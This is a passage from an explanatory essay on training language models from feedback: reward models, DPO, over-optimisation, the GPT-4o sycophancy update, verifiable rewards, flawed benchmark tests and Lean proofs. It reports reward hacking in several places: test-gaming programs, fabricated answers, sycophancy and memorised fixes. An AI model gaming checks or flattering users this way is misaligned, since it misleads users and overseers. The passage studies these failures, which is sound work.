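In their model, people value behaviour by its features. A result's value is the sum of each feature's strength times its worth to the person, but a judge's score uses the strengths the judge believes are present. One of their examples is computer code with security flaws. Suppose a judge overlooks the flaw in one working program and gives it 5 points, but notices the flaw in another working program and gives it −3. Given what the judge believed in each case, the learner can work out that working code is worth 5 and a flaw −8, so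 the first program's true value is also −3.

If the judge had overlooked every flaw, no calculation could recover the −8, because a reward function that gave extra points for flaws would fit the judge's scores just as well. Lang and Forré prove that a learner can recover the true values if the features of every possible result can be written as weighted sums of the features that the judge believed were present in the examples. The judge can be wrong about some examples, as long as the learner has an accurate description of those errors.

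In earlier tests with a simulated judge, Lang and colleagues tried four versions of a task in which a program installs software and the judge sees only a log. Standard training never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the judge's limited view found it in three of the four versions, but the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck, because the feedback wasn't enough to determine what the judge wanted.

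These tests gave the learner an exact description of the judge's beliefs, which nobody has for a real person. Lang and Forré show that a broader set of features can be enough if the judge's own features and beliefs can be calculated from it as weighted sums. They suggest taking these features from the internal workings of large AI models, but haven't tested this.

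## Chat assistants: judging a few replies out of a vast number

Someone who writes a model answer for a chat assistant labels one reply out of perhaps 10^235, and many of the others may be just as good. In Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, Paul Christiano considers a system that learns from a database of questions and human answers. Training usually gives a payoff of 0 to any answer that doesn't match the human one. For example, if the database says to soften butter quickly by grating it, an answer that suggests cutting it into small cubes gets 0. Designers can give partial credit for similar answers or store several answers to each question, but Christiano thinks these measures are very incomplete.

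Copying human answers can also teach a system habits that don't suit it. People seldom need to admit that they don't know a common-sense fact, so a system that imitates them may learn to guess. It also can't learn to outperform them on questions that are easy for it. Users point out its particular mistakes or ask it to clarify its answers, which rarely happens in the same way between humans. Like the cloned driving policies, it therefore meets situations that its training data doesn't cover.

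Alternatively, people can score the answers the system gives. Any good answer can then earn credit, however unusual it is. But while ImageNet's labels can train any number of classifiers, these scores go out of date, because further training changes an assistant's answers and a new assistant gives different ones. People would have to keep judging for as long as training continued.

Christiano therefore suggests training an evaluator to predict people's scores while using its predictions to train the question-answering system. This evaluator is a reward model, like the one in the backflip experiment. Christiano is unsure whether it should predict scores or judgements of which of two answers is better, but notes that such comparisons can stay the same as the system improves. A score might have to change, because an early system's answer that people scored 8 out of 10 might deserve only 5 once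 better answers are common.

### Rankings from about 40 contractors

OpenAI trained a reward model for InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The company hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, which partly measured how well they could spot harmful replies. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to work out what someone else wanted.

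GPT-3 first learned from demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine replies to each of another 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four replies gives six comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36, so the rankings produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons in total.

These comparisons overlap, because each of nine ranked replies appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after seeing the data once, meaning it fitted the training replies too closely to judge new ones well. They solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example. They used the loss from the backflip experiment, averaged over those pairs.

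Reinforcement learning then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts for which nobody had judged any replies. The reward for reply y to prompt x was

r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the policy gives the reply, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it. The second term penalises the policy for giving a reply more often than the starting model would. A reply that has become ten times as likely loses 2.3β points. The average of the logarithm over the policy's replies is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting towards strange replies that the reward model scores too highly.

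Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred replies from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The reward model correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by the contractors who trained it and 70% of those made by other contractors. Pairs of contractors agreed 73% of the time, so the reward model agreed with a contractor about as often as another contractor did.

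Those models are long out of date, but reward models remain in use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company was combining several reward signals, including whether replies were correct, safe and popular with users.

### Which replies should people judge?

Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between replies from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Judgements of the current policy's replies are probably more useful. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained several language models to judge answers, using the same method but answers from different sources. All of them became better at judging the kind of answer they had trained on, but the paper reports that the judges trained on other models' answers did not help to improve the policy.

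Even among the current policy's replies, some pairs are more informative than others. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Google DeepMind for choosing them. The policy, a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, writes 16 replies to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs. The reward model includes 100 small networks that start from different random weights, and each predicts which reply of a pair a person would choose. As in the backflip experiment, the algorithm requests a judgement on the pair for which these predictions vary most.

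Suppose half the networks predict a 90% chance that reply A beats reply B, and the other half predict a 10% chance. For another pair, C and D, every network predicts a 50% chance that C wins. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but an answer about A and B would be more useful because it would show which half of the networks is probably wrong. The networks all make the same prediction about C and D, so one more answer about that pair would improve them little.

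In one example, the prompt was to classify a remark about water-rich foods as positive or negative. The least informative pair of replies was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

Asghari and colleagues compared their method with an offline baseline, which collects all its comparisons from the starting model, fits a reward model once and then trains the policy. Their method updates both models after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the results the baseline achieved with 200,000. Some of this reduction came from judging replies from the current model, because a version that updated continuously but chose pairs at random also did much better than the baseline.

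A simulator judged these replies in place of people, using a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human judgements. The same simulator scored the final policies, so the test shows how quickly the method learns to produce replies that the simulator rates highly. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons could achieve what would otherwise take a billion, but this projection extends the fitted curves far beyond the data.

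### Training the policy without a reward model

A reward model is only a means of training the policy, so it may seem simpler to train the policy on the comparisons directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do this. Their method, known as DPO, starts from the same goal as InstructGPT, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from the starting model. The policy that does this best is

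π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible reply, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it for 10^235 replies. But the formula can be rearranged to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

The prediction of which reply a person will choose depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so Z(x) is the same for both and cancels out. The prediction therefore uses only the probabilities from the policy and the starting model. In effect, the policy serves as its own reward model, and a reply's reward depends on how much more likely training has made it.

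Suppose training has made reply A twice as likely as before and reply B half as likely. With β = 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 2 / (2 + 0.5), or 80%. The loss is 0.22 if the person prefers A and 1.61 if they prefer B. Each training step makes the preferred reply more likely and the other less likely, and the adjustment is bigger when the prediction was badly wrong.

DPO does not generate replies during training, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) adds that it needs less memory. In tests by Rafailov and colleagues with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than reinforcement learning.

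But DPO can leave the probabilities of unjudged replies almost unconstrained. Suppose the only judgement for a prompt is that A is better than B. One policy gives A 99% of the time and B 1%. Another gives A 9.9% of the time, B 0.1%, and an unjudged reply, C, the other 90%. A is 99 times as likely as B in both cases, so DPO's loss is the same. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would penalise the second policy for giving C so often if the starting model rarely gave it.

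*Ultra-DPO* (2026) found a related problem in practice. As DPO moved a policy further from the starting model, the policy kept getting better at predicting comparisons it had not seen, but its own replies eventually got worse. Reinforcement learning with a reward model showed no such decline over the range tested. For small changes to the starting model, however, DPO gave better replies than reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence.

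### Why the detour can help

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward model trained on a set of comparisons can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. Having the policy write new replies doesn't add any either, because the reward model judges them and no person does. By this argument, a reward model should never help. The paper proves that, under ideal conditions, training with a reward model and training the policy directly on the comparisons lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions.

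In their experiments, however, training with a reward model worked better than training directly on the human comparisons. Both methods trained Pythia language models to summarise text, using the same starting model, comparisons, training algorithm (DPO) and settings. In the reward-model method, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each text, a reward model trained on the human comparisons ranked them, and the policy learned from a comparison of the best with the worst. GPT-4o judged the results, and this method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The reward model could also improve a policy that had already trained directly on the same comparisons.

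Swamy and colleagues considered five existing or plausible explanations and found evidence against each:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The policy's own replies are inherently better to learn from | The reward model labels them, so they add no information about what people prefer |
| The reward-model route does better at keeping the policy close to the starting model | Both routes used the same penalty, but the gap remained |
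| Extra replies make the best policy easier to find | Nearly tripling the number of generated comparisons barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | A reward model still improved the directly trained policy when all the comparisons came from one model's replies |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar replies | They were also better on familiar replies, which this doesn't explain |

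The researchers acknowledge that these factors may still contribute, but their own explanation is that judging a reply can be simpler to learn than producing one. In their example, a policy has to know which way to turn at every point to produce a route through a maze, but judging the route only requires checking that it reaches the goal without going through a wall.

A simple rule usually takes fewer examples to learn. Once a reward model has learned such a rule, reinforcement learning can use computing power to find a policy that scores well under it. This limits the search to policies that are best for some simple rule, whereas DPO has to search all the policies it can represent.

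Two findings support this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as reward models the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Reward models also predicted unseen comparisons better than policies trained on the same data did.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that DPO can need far more comparisons than a reward model. In a task they constructed, the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, but a reward model fitted to use few features can have an error of roughly k ln(d)/n. If 10 out of 10,000 features matter, k ln(d) is about 92, so the reward model could need around a hundred times fewer comparisons, ignoring constants.

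Other experiments also favour reward models. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) identifies explicit reward modelling as a substantial reason why training in repeated rounds does better than training on a fixed set of comparisons. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy continuously without a reward model, but could not make this approach competitive with their own method.

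### When the advantage should vanish

If this explanation is right, a reward model should offer no advantage when judging outputs is as hard to learn as producing them. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first test, they shortened the summaries to two words, which made them much simpler to produce, and the reward model improved the win rate by only about one point.

They next replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a formula that roughly counts how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written summary. To predict this score, a reward model would need the human summary for each text, and a policy with that summary could copy it. As predicted, adding a reward model brought no improvement.

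The advantage should also disappear with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would determine the best policy in every situation. In the experiments, the gap stayed roughly the same as Swamy and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, which fits their explanation only if even the full data set is far too small to do that.

Direct training may be better if the reward model can't represent what people want. Shi and colleagues compare the two methods with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If the policy can represent the best behaviour but the reward model can't represent the true reward, DPO does at least as well as training with a reward model. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the best behaviour, training with a reward model does at least as well as DPO. If neither can, either method may do better.

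### Optimising a reward model too far

A reward model can be mostly right and still misdirect training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three replies, A, B and C, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting model produces A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a score for an irrelevant feature.

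Suppose that only C has this feature, with a score of 1. The reward model then gives A 0.54, B 0.36 and C 0.64. It ranks A and B correctly, and they make up 98% of the replies, so it looks reliable before training. The formula for the best policy shows what happens as a smaller β allows the policy to move further from the starting model:

| | A | B | C | Average score from the reward model | Average true quality |
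|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The reward model's score rises all the way down the table, but the true quality rises and then falls. Training mostly replaces B with A at first, and then mostly replaces A with C.

Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To avoid paying for huge numbers of human judgements, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised replies for the smaller models' scores and could check the gold model's score at every stage.

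One way to optimise is to have the policy write n replies and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score then changed by about d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gold score therefore rises until d reaches a/(2b) and then falls. They fitted this formula to data with up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

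Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely did better than guessing. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped, but training a reward model four times on the same ones didn't.

The fall in the gold score requires errors other than simple random noise, such as the bonus for C's irrelevant feature. If a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any gain in the score is a gain in true reward, so the policy still improves.

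More comparisons help, but with rapidly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The best gain in the gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%.

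The formula assumes that training on comparisons resembles picking the best of a limited number of replies. If the replies' rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average at most 3.0 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 10,000 at most 4.3. The theory also suggests how far to optimise, because the useful KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

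The exact formula is less certain than the slowdown. In the main test, a curve based on the logarithm fitted almost as well as one based on its square root. The theory also assumes that people choose which replies to compare without knowing anything about the replies' rewards. Asghari and colleagues' method uses earlier answers to choose the next pair, so this limit may not apply to it.

DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the quality of replies from models trained with DPO, as judged by GPT-4, follows the formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning.

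### Equally accurate reward models with different faults

A reward model's accuracy doesn't show what its errors will encourage. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama. Both agreed with about 80% of unseen comparisons. They then used each to train small Qwen and Llama policies by reinforcement learning, and measured true quality with two larger gold models.

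By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in the reward models' scores had no matching gain in the gold score. But the gold score levelled off instead of falling, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues did not use this penalty in most of their reinforcement learning experiments.

They also asked the policies ordinary factual questions, and questions about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist:

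| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions left unanswered | Replies inventing details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen model gave higher scores to confident, specific replies, so policies trained with it learned to make things up. The Llama model gave higher scores to replies that seemed diligent, so policies trained with it learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. They made up less, but they left 98% of factual questions unanswered, so they weren't much use.

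Wang and colleagues also tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. When a user suggested a wrong answer, both reward models scored replies that accepted it about the same as replies that didn't. The gold models scored the sycophantic replies much lower. Training left the policies about as likely to follow a wrong suggestion as before, presumably because becoming more sycophantic didn't increase their reward.

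### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update reached all users on 25 April. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

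The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so their feedback probably made the problem worse.

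OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave these signals, but invented numbers show how giving a useful signal more weight can change which reply scores higher. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user feedback counts a quarter as much as the main signal, the honest reply wins by 9.25 to 8.25. If it counts three quarters as much, the flattering reply wins by 12.75 to 11.75.

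OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. None of them tested specifically for sycophancy, and the results generally looked good. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but OpenAI judged their reactions partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If those clicks favour flattery in training, they will also favour it in a test. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

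OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. People click thumbs-up or thumbs-down soon after reading a reply, when they may not yet know whether the advice was good. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But in comments collected in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, who helped lead the InstructGPT project, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

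## Mathematics and programming: checking answers by program or rubric

Nobody can list every valid proof of a theorem or every program that meets a specification, but a program can often check a proposed one. A verifier is a program or model that checks whether a proposed answer is correct, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the result as the reward. A program that compares two numbers takes almost no computation, and flattery can't influence its result as it could influence the people who rated GPT-4o's replies.

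### Learning one multiplication

Suppose a language model has to work out 17 × 24. A person supplies the correct answer, 408, and a short program that compares it with the last number in the model's reply. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several solutions.
2. The program gives 1 to each solution that ends in 408 and 0 to the rest.
3. The training algorithm makes solutions that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.

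*Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (Wang, Gao and Ke, 2025) describes a common way to do the third step, called GRPO. It subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two solutions out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right solution then scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.58.

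To see what these scores do, imagine a very simple model that writes no working and stores one probability for each answer. One training step multiplies each probability by e^(s/8), where s is the sum of that answer's scores, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

| Answer | Times sampled | Score each time | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 2 | 1.73 | 25% | 39% |
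| 398 | 4 | −0.58 | 50% | 38% |
| 418 | 2 | −0.58 | 25% | 22% |

A real model uses the same billions of weights for every problem. If the right solutions split 24 into 20 and 4, the update may therefore also make the model more likely to split 26 into 20 and 6.

If all eight solutions are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 8% chance of getting at least one right solution in eight. Problems therefore can't be too easy or too hard for the current model.

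If the outputs were just numbers, the label "408" would be enough to fill a whole row of the table of judgements. Here the output is an entire written solution, so the comparison program judges any solution the model could write by checking only whether its last number is 408.

### Judging the answer or the steps

Three solutions to the same problem show what a check of the final answer can miss:

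| Solution | 17 × 20 | 17 × 4 | Total | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 340 | 68 | 408 | Right |
| Slip at the end | 340 | 68 | 398 | Wrong |
| Two errors that cancel out | 350 | 58 | 408 | Right |

The sound solution and the one with two errors get the same reward. GRPO also gives every word of a solution the same score, so it penalises the correct multiplications in the second solution as much as the faulty addition.

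Labels for individual steps would fix both problems, but Wang and colleagues note that they usually require large amounts of careful human annotation. They also note that in a difficult proof it may be hard to decide whether a single step is reasonable. Checking only the final answer avoids this work, but a model can then learn to write plausible steps that are wrong or unnecessary.

One method gets some information about solution steps without new labels. It takes existing solutions, hides some formulas or shuffles the steps, and rewards a model for restoring the original. The model then trains on final answers as usual. Across two small models and four mathematics tests, this raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by an average of about 10% in relative terms, which would take a model from 40% to 44%.

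For shuffled steps, the reward is the share of steps that the model puts back in their original positions. Only the original order earns the full reward, even when another order is equally good. Working out 17 × 4 before 17 × 20 is just as correct, for example, but it puts two of the three steps out of place and earns only 1/3.

### What one check can settle

In the three-output example by Hanneke and colleagues, a single check supplies information that may be missing from any number of demonstrations. The outputs can be thought of as three methods of proof. In ordinary tasks, method 1 works for every theorem, and either method 2 or method 3 also works, depending on the theorem. In the exceptional task, methods 2 and 3 work for every theorem and method 1 works for none.

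One check of method 1 is enough to tell the two kinds of task apart, but demonstrations that never use method 1 fit both.

Suppose the learner has only such demonstrations, and the task is exceptional with probability 1/3. In ordinary tasks, a coin flip decides for each theorem whether method 2 or method 3 works. On a new theorem, method 1 fails with probability 1/3. Method 2 fails only if the task is ordinary and method 3 is the one that works, which has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The same is true of method 3, with the roles swapped. So whichever method the learner chooses, it fails on a new theorem with probability 1/3, however many other theorems the learner has seen.

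A demonstration can't distinguish between two rules that both accept it, so the learner has to find an output that satisfies both. Any ordinary rule and the exceptional rule share exactly one correct method on each theorem. That method is method 2 on some theorems and method 3 on others, in a pattern that may be arbitrary, so the learner can't predict it.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that such overlaps determine in general whether a class of rules is learnable from demonstrations. Suppose there are finitely many outputs and at most ℓ of them are correct for any input. The class is then learnable from demonstrations exactly when the overlaps of up to ℓ + 1 of its rules are learnable from whole sets of correct outputs. Larger overlaps need not be considered, because if several sets of at most ℓ outputs have no output in common, neither do some ℓ + 1 or fewer of them. These can be any one of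 the sets and, for each output in it, another set that lacks that output.

The forms of feedback also differ in how many examples they require. Let ε be the permitted error rate, k the number of possible outputs and d a measure of how varied the rules are (for demonstrations, how varied their overlaps are). Ignoring constants and logarithms, these numbers of examples are enough:

| Feedback | Sufficient examples | Increase when ε falls from 1% to 0.1% |
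|---|---|---|
| Whole set of correct outputs | d/ε | 10 times |
| Right or wrong | kd/ε | 10 times |
| One demonstration per input | d/ε^ℓ | 10^ℓ times |

Learning from right-or-wrong feedback can thus take up to k times as much data as learning from whole sets. The extra data needed to learn from demonstrations grows as 1/ε^(ℓ−1). For some classes, no method can avoid this growth, but others need no more demonstrations than whole sets.

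For written proofs, both k and ℓ are enormous, so neither bound is much use by itself. But the factor k arises because the learner in the proof proposes outputs at random. A language model trained on a lot of mathematical text proposes correct solutions far more often than random guessing would, which is probably why checking them works in practice.

### Why copying correct answers can fail

Language models usually learn from demonstrations by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the policy that gives the demonstrated answers the highest probability. Joshi and colleagues show that this works well if the demonstrator chooses among correct answers in some simple way, but can fail if only the rule for what counts as correct is simple.

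The smallest example has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two possible rules. The strict rule accepts only 0, while the lenient rule accepts both. Suppose the strict rule is correct, so every demonstration is 0. A policy that maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations answers 0 to every training question. But the lenient rule also fits the demonstrations, so a policy that answers 0 to the training questions and 1 to every new question has the same likelihood, and all its new answers are wrong.

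One possible remedy is to consider only policies that choose evenly among all the answers that some rule accepts. Joshi and colleagues prove that this can fail too. Suppose rule A accepts 100 answers, the true rule B accepts 101, and they have only one answer in common, which the demonstrator always gives. A's policy gives that answer with probability 1/100 and B's with probability 1/101, so maximum likelihood picks A, and the learner is right 1% of the time.

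A learner could instead keep every rule that fits the demonstrations and give the answer that most of them accept. This handles both examples, but it may make nearly as many mistakes as there are rules. Joshi and colleagues do much better by giving each rule a weight, which starts at 1. For each question, the learner gives the answer with the most total weight behind it, sees a correct demonstration, and changes the weights:

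| Does the rule accept the demonstration? | Does it accept the learner's answer? | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| No | Either | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Unchanged |
| Yes | No | Doubled |

Nobody tells the learner whether its own answer was right, but it still makes at most log₂ N mistakes with N rules. With a million rules, it makes at most 19 mistakes, while the majority vote can make up to 999,999.

The proof uses the total weight of the rules. Doubling the weight of the rules that accept the demonstration but not the learner's answer adds their current weight to the total. Dropping the rules that accept the learner's answer but not the demonstration to 0 removes at least as much, because the learner chose the answer with the most weight. The total therefore never rises above its starting value, N. The true rule accepts every demonstration, so it never drops to 0, and its weight doubles each time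 the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes it weighs 2^M, which can't be more than N.

This limit doesn't depend on how many answers are possible or correct. It is consistent with the result of Hanneke and colleagues because their example has a different rule for every possible pattern of 2s and 3s. With n theorems there are 2^n + 1 rules, so the limit is about n mistakes, which is no better than learning each theorem separately. The method also has to store a weight for every rule, and if the rules are all the neural networks of a given size, there are far too many to store.

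Copying one stored answer causes a different problem for networks that fill in every part of an answer at once. Daimi (2026), in *Proximal Targets*, gives the example of a puzzle with two cells and two correct answers, (1, 2) and (2, 1). If the network can't tell which answer the data set has stored, it minimizes its loss by giving each digit a 50% chance in each cell. Picking each cell's digit separately can then produce (1, 1) or (2, 2), which are both wrong.

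Daimi trained a small network to solve Sudoku puzzles by repeatedly revising a draft grid. When trained towards one stored solution per puzzle, the network solved 96% of puzzles with a single solution but only 2.5% of puzzles with 2 to 64 solutions. A network four times as large did no better. When Daimi instead trained each revision towards the correct solution closest to the current draft, the original network solved 98.8% of the puzzles with several solutions.

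Some puzzles had more than 10,000 solutions, too many to list. For these, a search program started from the network's draft and found a correct answer to train towards. The network solved 93.8% of these puzzles, compared with none after standard training. Daimi points out that this resembles DAgger, with a program in place of the human expert. The search program acts as a labelling function that supplies a correct output suited to what the learner has just done, whereas a verifier would only have marked the draft wrong.

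### Correct programs that fail the tests

Verifiers make mistakes too. The usual verifier for programs is a set of tests, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how often the tests in one well-known benchmark are wrong. Each problem in the benchmark is a real fault in open-source software. A model is given the code and a description of the fault, and its repair counts as correct only if it passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI had already cleaned up the benchmark once, keeping 500 of 1,699 problems after three engineers reviewed each one.

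OpenAI then audited 138 of the 500 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded one particular way of writing the repair. One set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working repair without that name failed.
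- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single fault in a function, but the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 138 problems were unusually hard, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve those 82 legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

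Some models passed faulty tests anyway, apparently because they had memorized the published fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the problem description did not specify, and the model's reasoning included the detail that the software's developers had added it in about version 4.1. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and recommends the newer SWE-bench Pro.

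If tests like these provided the reward in training, a correct repair with the wrong function name would score 0, and training would make such repairs less likely. The model would gradually learn to guess what the tests require.

### When the answer key is wrong

Answer keys have similar problems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined 98 rejected answers to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts. The question or its official answer was at fault in 86 cases, the grader in 4, and the model in 8. Leaving out the faulty questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 47% to 79%. The corrected score may be somewhat too high, because an audit of rejected answers can't find wrong answers that the grader accepted. In another benchmark, on condensed matter physics, 30 of the 50 questions contained errors.

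For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), physicists wrote 50 unpublished research problems with answers that a grader could check. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right using a literature search and its own calculations, for an average of under $3 per problem.

When models are this accurate, a disagreement with the answer key may well be due to an error in the key. Suppose the key is wrong on 4% of questions and the model on 2%, independently. The two disagree on about 6% of questions, and in about two thirds of those the key is wrong. A designer who penalises the model for every disagreement would usually be penalising correct answers.

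### Wrong programs that pass

A verifier can also accept bad work. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the tests use three fixed lists. A program that stores the three expected results and returns the right one passes without sorting anything. New random lists would expose it, provided the check is complete. If the check only confirms that the output is in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. The check must also confirm that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

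Even when a check verifies everything required of an output, tests cover only some inputs. A program that fails on 1% of random lists has a 37% chance of passing a test on 100 random lists.

Accepting a wrong answer probably does more damage in training than rejecting a correct one. If a test rejects some correct programs, the learner can still find others that pass, but if the test has a loophole, training rewards the learner for using it. Suppose that in 100 attempts at a hard problem, 5 programs solve it, 10 use a loophole and 85 fail. All 15 that pass get the same positive score, so training rewards the loophole twice as often as a real solution. This is over-optimisation against a set of tests instead of a reward model.

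### What a Lean proof establishes

Mathematics has a much stricter verifier in Lean, a programming language in which people and models write proofs that a computer can check. A small central program, the kernel, confirms that each step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or how strange it looks. Unlike a test on 100 lists, a Lean proof about all numbers covers every case.

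A Lean proof can still contain gaps, because its author can write `sorry` in place of a missing step or add an unproved claim as an axiom. Lean can list every axiom that a proof depends on, so a careful grader also checks this list.

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what people intended. Take the claim that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A correct formal version is "for every n, there is a prime p such that p is greater than n and p + 2 is prime". Somebody might instead write "for every n, there is a prime p such that if p is greater than n, then p + 2 is prime", which is trivial to prove. When n is 2 or more, choose p = 2. Since 2 isn't greater than n, the "if" condition is false and the statement counts as true. For smaller n, p = 3 works. Lean would correctly accept this proof, even though it doesn't show that any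 large pairs exist.

Lean's definitions can also differ from ordinary usage. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who formalises a claim without knowing this may state something different from what they meant.

Someone therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. This matters especially when a model also writes the statement, because a reward for any accepted proof would encourage the model to write statements that are easy to prove. The same limit applies to proofs about software. Lean can establish that a sorting program always returns numbers in ascending order, but a program that always returns an empty list also meets that requirement.

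### Judging against a reference answer

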